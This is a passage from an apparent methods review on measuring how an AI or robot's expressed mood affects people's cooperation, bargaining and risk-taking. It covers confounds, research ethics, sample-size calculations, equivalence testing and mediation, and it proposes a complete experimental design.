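The effect of the facial expressions was significant only when people thought their opponent was a person, both for cooperation (p = 0.026, against 0.27 with a computer) and for concessions (p = 0.003, against 0.84). De Melo and colleagues concluded that believing an opponent is human strengthens the effect of an expression.

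The cooperation data barely support that conclusion. Cooperative faces raised cooperation by 18 percentage points with a supposed person and by 10 with a computer, but the margin of error on that 8-point gap exceeds 20 points either way. In *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch tested that gap in the same data and found it far from significant (p = 0.49). The analysis also left out the third of students who had not seen both joy and regret. The program showed these expressions only after a student cooperated, so most of the excluded students were people who rarely cooperated. The researchers report that including them gives the same pattern.

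The negotiation data are more convincing. The researchers published no test of the interaction, but their averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.02. Those figures also imply that only 12 people faced the angry "person", compared with 20 in each other group, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

In the 2011 experiment, students conceded more to an angry computer than to a happy one. De Melo and colleagues later acknowledged that they had given computer characters like these human names, such as "Ethan", which left it unclear what participants thought they were facing. When the researchers called the program a "computer agent" throughout, anger added only 10 points to the average concession.

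A larger experiment supports the idea that it matters whether people believe they are playing a person or a computer. In *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing*, De Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues (2018) had 281 people play three rounds against each of 18 opponents, half described as computers and half as people. The software made each participant's first two choices so that everyone saw the important expressions, and the researchers analysed only the third choice. Participants cooperated more with supposed people than with supposed computers when the faces were cooperative or neutral, but equally little with both when the faces were competitive (p = 0.002 for the interaction). Partial eta squared was 0.058 for the expressions and 0.022 for the interaction, so belief changed the effect of the faces but did not account for most of it.

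Believing that an opponent is a human or an AI can also matter less than expected. *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics* (Jahan and Mell, 2025) tested this by telling participants that a scripted negotiating opponent was either a human or an AI. Among the 82 people analysed, the label made no significant difference to how often they lied (p = 0.60) or how well they scored (p = 0.13), though people reported slightly more engagement with the supposed human (3.38 against 2.96, p = 0.049). The sample was too small to show that the label has no effect. The gap in scores was about a third of a standard deviation, and the true gap could plausibly be anything from zero to three-quarters of a standard deviation. The experiment also didn't vary the opponent's emotion, so it can't show whether the label changes the effect of a mood.

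*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared human partners with equally capable machines. People shared less with machines and felt less moral concern towards them, but trust and strategic choices in economic games were generally similar. A machine's mood may therefore influence people less through sympathy than through their expectations of what the machine will do.

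The simplest remedy is to tell participants that they are dealing with a machine, and to ask at the end whether they believed it. In the 2013 experiments, participants instead rated how human the character seemed. In the negotiation, even the character described as a person averaged only 3.84 out of 7, which could mean that participants doubted what they were told or just that they found the animation stiff.

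### How people play against current language models

Participants in 2013 may have seen little reason to think that a computer with a face had a mind. Language models hold conversations, so people may treat them differently even when the models express no mood. Two experiments from 2026 provide a baseline, and in both, researchers truthfully told participants when they were facing an AI.

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points over ten rounds. In each round, the first player made an offer. The second player could accept it or make a counteroffer, which the first player could accept or reject and make a final offer. Each rejection multiplied the points the first player could earn by 0.6 and those the second player could earn by 0.4. One group bargained with people and another with GPT-5.4. A third group also bargained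 with GPT-5.4, but the AI's earnings could become another participant's pay.

| | Person | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, with earnings that could go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by participants | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Participants' acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85% | 86% | 98% |

When bargaining, people offered the AI less than they offered a person, and they reported less anger and disappointment with it. This fits the earlier prediction that people feel little altruism toward a machine, so its anger can't reduce that altruism much. But people became more willing to accept an unequal offer when rejecting it could cost another person money. A real AI seller earns money for a company, so an experiment on its mood should specify who receives the machine's earnings and keep this the same in every condition.

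The AI almost always opened by offering 40 points. Rejecting that offer could not earn the participant more, because even a counteroffer that gave them all 100 points would be worth only 0.4 × 100 = 40. People who rejected it were either giving up points to object to the split or miscalculating. Because accepting is clearly the best response, researchers could use the same game to test whether an insulting tone makes people reject more offers even though it loses them points.

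In the second experiment in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played the prisoner's dilemma in seven series of rounds, with an 80% chance of another round after each round. Most played against GPT-5.2.

| Opponent and communication | Participants' cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each series | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% |
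| Another person, chat before every round | 76% |

A single ordinary conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, more than three times the effect of cooperative faces in the 2020 experiment by de Melo and Terada. If a researcher compared a cheerful chatbot with a silent program, most of the difference could come from the chance to agree on a plan. With chat, cooperation was also already at 85%, so a friendly mood could add at most 15 points, and a null result would be weak evidence that friendliness cannot increase cooperation.

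The difference between the AI and the human partner is less certain, at 8.4 points overall (p = 0.051) and 3.0 in the last three series. The groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while the human group and the group without chat played in Birmingham. Differences between the two student populations could explain an 8-point effect, though probably not a 35-point one. Participants also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI before each round, compared with 40 seconds with a person.

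### Distraction and rivalry

A robot that talks during a game takes up attention whatever its mood, and even its gaze can affect a decision. *Robot's Social Gaze Affects Conflict Resolution but not Conflict Adaptations* describes an experiment in which people could give the robot iCub honest or deceptive feedback. They chose deception less often just after it had made eye contact. The article also discusses the idea that keeping track of another agent leaves less attention for the task.

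A scornful robot might lower players' scores only because its talking distracts them. A study can rule this out by including a neutral robot whose remarks match the scornful ones in length, timing and voice. Suppose players average 100 points with a silent robot, 94 with a neutral talker and 91 with a scornful one. Talk of any kind lowers scores by 6 points and scorn lowers them by another 3, but a researcher who compared only the scornful and silent robots would attribute all 9 points to scorn. An insult may still distract people for longer than a neutral comment about the weather. If so, that extra distraction is part of how the robot's expressed mood affects scores, so the study doesn't need to rule it out.

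Hostile talk can also make people try harder. Yip (2018) found that trash talk between human competitors could raise motivation by creating a feeling of rivalry. The researchers add, in an account on Knowledge at Wharton, that targets of trash talk cared more about seeing the speaker lose than about maximising their own rewards.

A spiteful player might turn down 5 points to take 4 and make the robot lose 5. To tell spite from confusion, researchers can let players give up a small, clearly stated number of points to reduce the robot's score. A player who wants revenge has a reason to do this that a distracted player lacks.

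### Guessing the purpose of the study

A demand effect arises when participants work out what the researcher expects and change their behavior in response. Someone who hears a robot call them terrible every few rounds may decide that the study is about cracking under pressure, then play along or resist. If an effect appears mainly among people who guessed the hypothesis, it may be a demand effect. Experiments that show each person several moods are especially prone to this problem. In the 2018 experiment, participants met smiling, neutral and competitive characters in turn, so they could easily notice what was changing.

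Researchers can make a study's purpose harder to guess by showing each person only one mood, describing the study in general terms, and leaving all questions about mood until after the last decision. They should ask an open question, such as "What do you think this study was about?", before any question that mentions mood. As with people who fail a manipulation check, those who guess correctly should stay in the main analysis, but a second analysis without them can show how much the result depends on them.

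Concealing part of a treatment may make it easier to ignore, as the Osaka experiment illustrates. To limit demand effects, Fu and colleagues told the third group only that a participant's own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, without saying outright that an AI's earnings could go to another participant. Most people understood the rule, but many reported that it hadn't strongly affected their decisions.

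### Novelty, learning and order

People may respond strongly to a robot's mood because they have never met a robot. In *Seeing eye to eye*, participants handled a simulated emergency with a robot's help and looked at the robot more at the start than later. Novelty is one possible reason, but the robot also had more to tell them at the start. Chatbots are now less novel. In Osaka, 86% of participants used ChatGPT regularly, and only four had never used it.

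Comparing a scornful robot with a neutral one prevents novelty from creating a false difference between groups, because both robots are equally unfamiliar. The comparison doesn't show whether scorn would still affect decisions after a month. To test that, researchers need to run several sessions on different days and report the result of each separately. If the effect shrinks steadily, it may depend on novelty, or people may have learned that the remarks carry no information.

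Learning can look like an effect of mood when one mood always comes first. When people played GPT-5.2 without chat, both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three series and in 52% in the last three, although nobody had changed the AI's manner. If the researchers had given it a neutral face early on and a friendly one later, they could have mistaken the 18-point rise for an effect of the friendly face. The Osaka participants also made lower opening offers and accepted unequal ones more often as they gained experience.

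Counterbalancing corrects for learning, but not for the lingering effect of a mood. Suppose practice has no effect, and players score 100 with an encouraging robot and 90 with a scornful one. Scorn lowers the next session's score by 4, while encouragement has no lasting effect. Players who meet the encouraging robot first score 100 and then 90. Those who meet the scornful one first score 90 and then 96. Across both orders, the encouraging robot averages 98 and the scornful one 90, so the estimated effect is 8 points instead of the true 10. The first sessions alone give the correct difference of 10, so researchers should always report them separately.

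### Money, results and an opponent that adapts

Fixed pay, as in the Pepper game, gives people no financial reason to choose carefully, and a lottery gives them only a weak one. If 126 players compete for one $100 prize, with chances in proportion to their points, an average player's chance is worth about 80 cents, and scoring 10% more adds only 8 cents.

The two 2026 experiments used a stronger method, paying people for one randomly selected part of the session (a single round in Osaka, a whole series in the GPT-5.2 experiment). Any decision could count, and the researchers could set higher stakes for each one than if they had paid for all of them. In Osaka, each point was worth 40 yen, so a participant who offered a person 3.5 more points than they offered an AI gave up an extra 140 yen if the computer selected that round. To test directly whether stakes matter, a researcher could randomly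 assign people to low or high pay within each mood.

Results can also change a player's mood. If a scornful robot distracts players, they may lose more often and become unhappy because they lost. Their unhappiness would look like contagion even if the robot's tone had no direct effect on their feelings. Measuring mood before players see any results avoids this problem, as does giving both groups the same wins and losses. Hiding all results until the end also works, but it may make the robot's remarks easier to believe, as in the Pepper game.

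A language model that adapts its play can, like a tit-for-tat program, turn a small effect of mood into a large one. Without chat, GPT-5.2 punished a defection for an average of 2.4 rounds, so a single defection prompted by a gloomy tone could lead to a long run of mutual defection. To limit this, researchers can fix the opening moves for everyone, as in the 2018 experiment. They should also publish the machine's moves in each condition, so that readers can check whether it played the same way against each group.

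### Deceiving and insulting participants

Researchers have a practical reason to pretend that a machine is a person. In *Agent or Avatar?*, De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch advise that virtual characters are likely to have the most influence when participants believe people control them. To create that belief in the 2013 experiments, the researchers had participants choose avatars and used a server to keep pairs of them in step, so that each seemed to be playing the other. They explained the deception in person afterwards.

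Participants can agree to take part in a study without knowing its exact hypothesis, but if researchers lie to them about their opponent, they have agreed to something that isn't happening. The deception can also cost them money. People who thought their angry opponent was a person lowered their demands much more than people who knew it was a computer, and points determined their chances in a $100 lottery. Researchers can correct the false belief afterwards, but they also need to compensate participants for any earnings they lost because of it.

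Insults can also harm participants. Someone who leaves the laboratory believing they are a terrible player may keep that belief, particularly if the game seemed to test intelligence. *Agent or Avatar?* lists fewer ethical concerns among the advantages of virtual characters, and cites a virtual version of Milgram's obedience experiments, whose original participants believed they were giving someone painful electric shocks. Using a virtual victim avoids suffering, but that advantage doesn't apply when the participant is the one being insulted.

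A useful debriefing therefore reveals the hypothesis and also explains that the researchers chose the remarks before the game and would have used them however well the person played. Showing participants the encouraging script beside the discouraging one makes this easier to believe. But a debriefing can't undo an unpleasant half-hour, and online participants who close the page early may never see it. It may also lead people to distrust the instructions in later experiments, even when those instructions are honest.

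It is better to limit the harm in advance. Researchers can use the mildest remarks that participants will still notice, aim them at the game instead of the person, and let people stop without losing their pay. If a live language model writes the remarks, they also need to screen each message before the participant sees it. An ethics committee should review the plan, as one did for Jahan and Mell, whose participants also learned about the deception afterwards.

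Many experiments don't need to tell participants anything false about their opponent. Anwar and Georgalos told people when they were playing an AI, and used real people in the human comparison group. Telling the truth also makes the result more relevant when the question is how people respond to AI systems.

### A checklist for published studies

A warning sign in this table doesn't make a study worthless, but it identifies an explanation that the study hasn't ruled out.

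| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Who did participants think they were facing? | The researchers presented a program as a person, or gave it a human name. |
| What did the comparison group experience? | It met a silent machine, no machine or only the opposite mood. |
| Did only the mood change? | The machine's advice, accuracy, offers or moves also differed. |
| Could participants guess the purpose? | Each person saw several moods, or answered questions about mood before deciding. |
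| Did the order vary? | One mood always came first, or the study gives no separate results for first sessions. |
| How long did people spend with the machine? | They had one short session with an unfamiliar robot. |
| Did choices affect pay? | Participants received a flat fee, rated imagined choices or had a tiny chance of a prize. |
| When did researchers measure participants' own mood? | They measured it only after participants knew whether they had won. |
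| Was there room for an effect? | Nearly everyone already cooperated, or nearly everyone already defected. |
| Whom did the analysis leave out? | Exclusions depended on what people did or noticed after the display began. |
| Did the researchers test the difference they claim? | An effect was significant in one group and not in another, with no test of the interaction. |
| Is the evidence new? | Another paper by the same team reports the same participants and averages. |

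## Sample size, analysis and a complete design

An experiment that avoids every problem on that checklist can still have too few participants to show anything. Before choosing a sample size, researchers have to decide how small an effect they want to detect, how often they will accept a false positive (usually 5% of the time) and how much power they want, which is the chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Most researchers aim for at least 80% power. Lakens explains that researchers who follow this convention treat a false positive as four times as serious as a missed effect, because they accept a 5% risk of a false positive and a 20% risk of missing a real effect.

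### From a published effect to a sample size

The best starting points are the two large prisoner's dilemma experiments with expressive faces. Partial eta squared for emotion was 0.024 in the 2020 experiment by de Melo and Terada and 0.015 in the larger one that followed. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, gives a formula for converting partial eta squared (η²) to Cohen's d:

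d ≈ 2 × √(η² / (1 − η²))

For 0.024, this gives 2 × √(0.024 / 0.976), or about 0.31. The number of people needed in each of two groups is then roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-positive rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Using unrounded values of d, the results are:

| Effect to detect | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion in the 2020 experiment (η² = 0.024) | 0.31 | 160 |
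| Emotion in the larger experiment (η² = 0.015) | 0.25 | 258 |
| Brysbaert's default for psychology | 0.40 | 100 |
| Smallest effect that a study the size of the Pepper experiment reliably finds | 0.89 | 20 |

An effect size of d = 0.31 is easy to miss. If a researcher picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw cooperative faces would cooperate more about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the faces had no effect.

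These figures are approximate. The sample-size formula uses the normal curve instead of the slightly wider t distribution, which hardly matters in large groups, but with 20 people per group the detectable d is about 0.91. The conversion formula applies only when each group contains different people. Brysbaert warns that the factor of 2 disappears when the same people experience both conditions, so keeping it doubles d and makes the required sample look a quarter of its correct size. The formula also assumes two equal groups, but the 0.015 comes from a comparison of three kinds of face. If only the cooperative faces made a difference, that figure implies a d of 0.26 and about 230 people per group. Partial eta squared also leaves out the variation caused by the opponent's strategy, so the calculation suits a new experiment in which everyone faces the same strategy.

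The published effect is uncertain. Lakens points out that eta squared tends to overestimate the true effect, and gives a correction that reduces 0.024 to 0.020, which raises the required sample from 160 to 188 people per group. Sampling error adds much more uncertainty, because the 95% confidence interval for d in the 2020 experiment runs from about 0.09 to 0.53. The required sample is about 1,900 people per group at the low end of that interval and 56 at the high end. An AI that people know is an AI may also influence them less than the supposed humans did in both experiments.

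Researchers can plan for the smallest effect they would care about instead of relying on such an uncertain number. De Melo and Terada planned for an effect of d = 0.4 with 95% power, which required 327 people. If the true effect was d = 0.31, the 321 people they analysed gave about 79% power.

### What 20 people per group can show

If the true effect of a machine's mood is d = 0.31, a study with 20 people per group will find a significant difference only about one time in six. Any significant difference it does find will exaggerate the effect, because in groups that small d must reach about 0.64 to be significant. A literature made up of small, significant studies can therefore make mood seem at least twice as influential as it is.

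Brysbaert considers pilot studies almost worthless for estimating effect sizes, and gives research on age and vocabulary as an example. Large studies have consistently found that older adults know more words than younger ones, but studies with about 20 people produced values of d from −1.5, a huge advantage for the young, to 2.5, an even larger one for the old. The Pepper pilot had only one person in each condition, too few to predict even the direction of the main result. A pilot can still show whether the software works and whether people notice the mood.

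### Many choices from few people

Treating the 700 choices in each Pepper group as independent would ignore that they came from only 20 people. *Data analysis in medical education research* criticises a similar mistake in a study where six trainee doctors each interpreted eight heart traces and the researchers analysed a "sample size of 48". One doctor's eight answers resemble each other because a doctor who is good at reading traces will read most of them well. The study therefore had between six and 48 independent observations.

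A standard formula estimates where in that range a study falls. Let m be the number of choices per person and ρ the share of the variation in choices that comes from differences between people. The effective number of independent choices is the total number of choices divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the 700 choices in each Pepper group are equivalent to 700 / 4.4, or about 159, independent choices. Doubling the number of rounds to 70 would raise this only to about 177, while doubling the number of players would raise it to about 318. Extra rounds measure each player more precisely, but they don't show how other players would react.

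*Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* reports that at least 53% of papers in five leading neuroscience journals used data with this structure. It explains that ordinary t-tests and regressions treat these observations as independent, which makes standard errors too small and false positives more common.

The simplest analysis is to calculate one number for each participant, such as the share of rounds in which they cooperated, and compare those numbers between groups. Another option is a multilevel model, which estimates the effect of mood while allowing each person their own starting level. In *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*, McNabb and Murayama (2021) argue that the simpler method is often enough, because the two are mathematically equivalent when everyone contributes the same number of observations. A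 multilevel model becomes more useful when some people contribute much less data than others.

Researchers can also resample whole participants. A computer draws 20 players at random from each group, allowing repeats, and keeps all 35 choices of every player it draws. It calculates the difference between the groups, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of those differences gives an approximate confidence interval, although it tends to be slightly too narrow with only 20 people per group. Resampling individual choices would repeat the mistake of treating each player's choices as independent.

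### Applying this to λ and pump counts

Resampling whole players is the easiest way to estimate the margin of error for the difference in λ that Roth and colleagues reported, because it keeps their method of fitting one λ to each group. For example, if individual players' values of λ had a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap of 0.076 between the encouraged and discouraged groups would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.27. With the same standard deviation, detecting a true gap of 0.076 with 80% power would take about 240 people per group.

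Fitting λ separately for each player is harder, because 35 choices give a noisy estimate and someone who always picks the best gate has an infinite λ. If everyone faces the same rounds, researchers can instead compare the average expected payoff of each player's choices, which is always finite. Another option is a hierarchical model, which estimates a typical value for each group and a value for each individual at the same time, so information about the group limits extreme individual estimates. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) uses one to study repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. Researchers should compare the group values within the model, because a t-test on the individual estimates would ignore their uncertainty and the fact that the model has already pulled them towards an average.

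Pooling can also distort the size of an effect when players differ in skill. *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression* (2008) proves this for odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If scorn halves every player's odds of choosing the best gate, a strong player's chance falls from 90% to 82% and a weak player's from 30% to 18%. Their average falls from 60% to 50%, which reduces the pooled odds by a third rather than half. With two options, the quantal response formula has the same form as logistic regression, so a pooled λ can also understate how much a mood changes each person's choices.

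If people vary as much in the balloon task as the adolescents in the experiment by Di Dio and colleagues, detecting a 10% change would take about 152 people per group. A Poisson model, which treats pumps as independent, would imply that two people per group were enough.

Other balloon studies avoid this error. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* models the number of pumps on each unburst balloon, with a separate starting level for each participant. *Prefrontal tDCS modulates risk-taking in male violent offenders*, a study of electrical brain stimulation, uses a similar model but also adjusts for how many balloons burst. That adjustment would be risky in an experiment on mood. If a cheerful AI system makes people pump more, they will burst more balloons, so holding bursts constant removes part of the effect. A better way to control for luck is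 to make each balloon burst at the same point for everyone, as in *Relationship of the balloon analog risk task to neurocognitive impairment*.

### Choosing the tests in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size, exclusions and planned tests before collecting data. Its main purpose is to stop researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked. Brysbaert cites a demonstration by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn that this flexibility can raise the false-positive rate from 5% to more than 30%. The choice of test can matter even when every option seems reasonable. For example, one of de Melo and Terada's two tests of the interaction between faces and strategy was significant and the other was not. Readers can judge such a result more easily if a preregistration shows which test came first.

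A preregistration should name one primary outcome. Someone who tests 12 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false positive. Even when the effects are real, teams that run many tests in small studies can each report a different discovery. Brysbaert describes simulations by Maxwell in which two factors and their interaction all had medium-sized effects, but each of the four groups had only ten people. At least one effect was significant in 71% of the simulated studies, and all three were significant in only 4%.

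When several outcomes matter, researchers can use the Holm correction. With three tests, they rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare them with 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05 in turn, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the p-values are 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, only the first counts as significant. Keeping 80% power at 0.0167 takes about a third more people than at 0.05, so adding outcomes "just in case" means recruiting a larger sample.

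### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A non-significant result doesn't show that an AI system's expressed mood has no effect, but researchers often draw this kind of conclusion. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant test.

An equivalence test can show that an effect is smaller than a chosen limit, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. The researcher first sets the smallest effect worth caring about, such as a d of 0.2 in either direction. Two one-sided tests check whether the data rule out effects of 0.2 or more and of −0.2 or less. If both are significant, the true effect is probably between the two limits. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits.

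Combining the method with an ordinary significance test gives four possible results. The effect can differ from zero and be large enough to matter, or at least not provably too small. It can differ from zero but be too small to matter, which happens in very large studies. It can be indistinguishable from zero and provably too small to matter. Or the data can be too imprecise to support any of these conclusions, which is the usual result of a small study.

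Lakens calculates that if the true effect is zero, a study needs 191 people per group for 80% power to rule out effects beyond 0.3. It needs 429 per group to rule out effects beyond 0.2, and 1,713 for effects beyond 0.1. A study as small as the Pepper experiment could rule out only very large effects, since with 20 people per group the limit is about 0.93.

Researchers should set the limit before they see the data, preferably in meaningful units. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. On a 100-millimetre pain scale, patients with back pain first say they feel "slightly better" after an improvement of 9 millimetres, so a smaller difference may not be worth treating. In a study of an AI's expressed mood, the limit could be a number of rounds or an amount of money. A seller might care about a smaller shift than a psychologist would, because a 1% change in what each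 customer pays can add up over a million sales. Lakens stresses that an equivalence test doesn't show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone.

### Why mediation analysis doesn't prove a causal route

De Melo and Terada used mediation analysis to trace the effect of the faces to expectations, and described the method as one that helps to establish causality. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* states that associations from such an analysis "do not necessarily imply causation". This stricter view is right for De Melo and Terada's experiment because they randomised only the faces, not the expectations.

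*Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* illustrates the difficulty with a health programme that might improve people's diets by changing what they consider normal to eat. Random assignment shows whether the programme changes norms and whether it changes diets, but not whether norms change diets, because people who adopt healthier norms may differ from the others in many ways. *Description, prediction and causation* calls this the "mediation paradox" and gives personality as an example of a hidden common cause.

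Mediation analysis can attribute an effect to the wrong cause. Suppose a smiling opponent makes everyone like it more, which raises cooperation by 5 percentage points. The smile also raises everyone's expectation of cooperation by 10 points, but expectations don't affect anyone's choices. Trusting people both expect more cooperation and cooperate more, so each extra point of expectation goes with half a point of cooperation. Mediation analysis would multiply 10 by 0.5 and wrongly attribute the entire 5-point effect to expectations.

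If trust affects both expectations and choices, mediation analysis can give a wrong answer, and adding participants only makes that answer more precise. Measuring trust and adjusting for it would help, but researchers can't measure every common cause. A better method is double randomisation, which uses two experiments. In the first, researchers randomly assign whether the opponent smiles and measure participants' expectations. In the second, they randomly assign the expectations, for example by telling some participants how often the opponent will cooperate, and measure choices. Mediation analysis is still useful for suggesting which route to test.

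### A complete experiment

The following design tests whether a language model's tone changes people's decisions, and whether it does so because they read the tone as information. It has six groups, one for each combination of the AI's tone (cheerful, neutral or scornful) and whether that tone is related to the moves the AI will make.

In each of 20 rounds, the player and the AI each choose project green or project blue, the neutral labels de Melo and Terada used in their game. Blue pays the player £2 whatever the AI does. Green pays £4 if the AI also chooses green and nothing otherwise. If the AI chooses green with probability q, green pays £4 × q on average, so it is the better choice when q is above one half. A prisoner's dilemma would be less suitable because, in a single round, a player who cared only about money would have the same best choice whatever the opponent did.

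A program sets all the AI's moves before the session:

| AI's tone | Tone related to moves | Tone unrelated to moves |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | Green in 14 of 20 rounds | Green in 10 of 20 rounds |
| Neutral | Green in 10 of 20 rounds | Green in 10 of 20 rounds |
| Scornful | Green in 6 of 20 rounds | Green in 10 of 20 rounds |

The moves have to differ in the middle column, because otherwise the tone wouldn't predict anything. The program hides every result until players have made all 20 choices, so that the difference doesn't influence them directly.

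Researchers truthfully tell all players that the opponent is an AI language model, that nobody receives its winnings, and that green and blue moves are equally common across all the AI opponents in the study. They also truthfully tell half the players that an AI's tone is related to how often it chooses green, and the other half that a computer picked the tone at random. They don't say which tone goes with which move, so players have to work that out themselves.

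The language model writes the messages but isn't given the moves, so it can't reveal them. Every group chats with the AI for the same length of time, because even an ordinary chat greatly increased cooperation with GPT-5.2. The model then makes one remark before each round, and the remarks are of similar length in all conditions. Software blocks promises, advice and comments on the player's choices. Scornful remarks are about the game or the weather rather than the player, which is kinder and avoids giving feedback.

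| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Consent, questions about mood, tiredness and hunger, then instructions and a quiz |
| 5–8 | Random assignment and a short chat with the AI |
| 8–16 | Twenty rounds, with no results |
| 16–20 | Questions about the player's own mood, the AI's likely moves, the purpose of the study and the AI's tone, in that order |
| 20–27 | Twenty balloons, without the AI |
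| 27–30 | Results, explanation and payment |

The primary outcome is the share of rounds in which each player chooses green. Players' own mood and their prediction of the AI's moves are secondary outcomes. The balloon task tests whether any change in mood affects later risk-taking. Twenty balloons should be enough, since *The Predictive Value of Impulsivity and Risk-Taking Measures for Substance Use* reports reliability of about 0.6 for the first ten, about 0.8 for the next ten, and little improvement after that.

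Each player receives £3, plus the earnings from one randomly chosen round and one randomly chosen balloon, at 5 pence per pump. The total averages about £6. Before assigning a tone, researchers exclude anyone who fails the quiz twice. After that, they exclude nobody for choosing oddly, failing to notice the tone or guessing the purpose of the study. They also report how many people drop out of each group.

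### How many people the design needs

The main test is whether the gap in green choices between the cheerful and scornful groups depends on whether tone is related to moves. The difference between two gaps has twice the variance of a single gap, so this test needs twice as many people per group. According to the blog Data Colada, if a study has 80% power to find an effect, a second study with equally large groups has only 51% power to show that the effect disappears under a new condition. If the effect shrinks by 70% instead of disappearing, each group needs to be four times as large.

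Many psychologists have underestimated this requirement. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examines 159 studies and estimates their median power to detect a typical interaction at 18%. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) cites an analysis of 131 replication attempts, in which only 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. Schweizer and Köppel think low power is a likely reason, though interactions are also easy to find by searching through subgroups.

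If the tone has an effect of 0.25 when it is informative and none when it isn't, the design needs 516 people in each of the six groups. De Melo and Terada aimed for 340 participants and excluded 19, mostly because of incomplete sessions or data errors. Recruiting 550 per group, or 3,300 in total, would allow for similar losses. Paying the players would cost roughly £19,000.

The preregistered tests would be:

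1. The primary test is whether the gap between cheerful and scornful groups differs depending on whether tone is related to moves, at the 5% level.
2. Researchers then test the gap in each half of the experiment separately, with a Holm correction for the two tests.
3. An equivalence test checks whether each gap is smaller than 6 percentage points, or just over one round in 20. If the standard deviation is 30 points, this corresponds to a d of 0.2, and the test has about 88% power when the true gap is zero.
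4. Tests of players' own mood, their predictions and their balloon pumps are secondary and share another Holm correction.

Each player contributes one number to each test, so the 20 rounds don't inflate the sample size. The neutral groups show whether any gap comes from cheerfulness or scorn, but with less certainty. If neutral players fall halfway between the other two groups, each difference is about 0.12, and 516 people per group give about 50% power. Combining the two halves of the experiment raises power to 80%, but only if tone has the same effect in both.

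### Three invented outcomes

The results below are invented. Each number is the average for the cheerful group minus the average for the scornful group, with a 90% confidence interval. Players rate their own mood from 1 to 9. In all three cases, the cheerful group rates its AI as far happier than the scornful group rates its own, so players noticed the tone.

| Measure | Only felt mood shifts | Choices shift when tone informs | Tight null |
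|---|---|---|---|
| Player's own mood | 0.60 (0.47 to 0.73) | 0.10 (−0.03 to 0.23) | 0.05 (−0.08 to 0.18) |
| Green choices, tone related to moves | 1.5 points (−1.6 to 4.6) | 14 points (10.9 to 17.1) | 1.0 point (−2.1 to 4.1) |
| Green choices, tone unrelated to moves | 1.0 point (−2.1 to 4.1) | 1.0 point (−2.1 to 4.1) | 0.5 points (−2.6 to 3.6) |

If only felt mood shifts, the AI's tone affects people's feelings but doesn't change their choices by as much as 6 points. That would support the first step of contagion without the second. It wouldn't prove contagion, because scorn is unpleasant and may make people feel worse without their catching the AI's mood. The researcher should also check the predictions of players who knew the AI's tone was related to its moves. Some may have expected a cheerful AI to cooperate, while others suspected a trap. The effects on their choices could then cancel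 out on average, but their predictions would vary more than those of players who knew the tone was random.

In the second outcome, tone changes choices by 14 percentage points when it is related to the AI's moves and by almost nothing when it isn't. The difference between these effects is 13 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 18). This is strong evidence for the inference route, and it doesn't depend on mediation analysis because the researchers randomly assigned whether the tone was informative. The mood's influence doesn't necessarily harm players' decisions. Suppose players chose green 58% of the time with the cheerful AI, 51% with the neutral one and 44% with the scornful one. Each shift from 51% raises a player's average pay by about 6 pence, because the cheerful AI chooses green more often. The same habit would cost players money if a company made its AI cheerful while it played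 selfishly.

In the third outcome, every interval for choices lies inside the 6-point limits. This is much more informative than a non-significant result from a small study. With 20 people per group, the 90% interval would extend about 16 points either side of the estimate, so a shift of three rounds in 20 could go unnoticed. Before accepting the null, the researcher should ask why players ignored a tone that they knew was related to the AI's moves. They may have misunderstood the instructions or not known which way to read the tone, and their quiz answers and predictions would help show which.

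If players did understand, the tight null result would rule out all but small effects of an AI's tone in a half-hour text conversation with about £2 at stake. It would be weaker evidence about customers who have used the same assistant for months, or who hear its voice. The random-tone half of the experiment also differs from ordinary life, because companies rarely tell customers that a chatbot's cheerfulness means nothing. A useful follow-up would add a group that isn't told where the tone comes from.

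## Testing mood effects in assistants, companions and sales agents

In the design above, a player spends half an hour with an AI that gains nothing from the player's choices. A commercial assistant may talk to the same customer every day for months and adapt to what they say. Its company may also earn more when the customer buys something, picks a particular fund or keeps talking. Mood could matter more in these conditions, but its effect is harder to isolate because a company that changes its assistant's tone can change the assistant's goals and advice at the same time.

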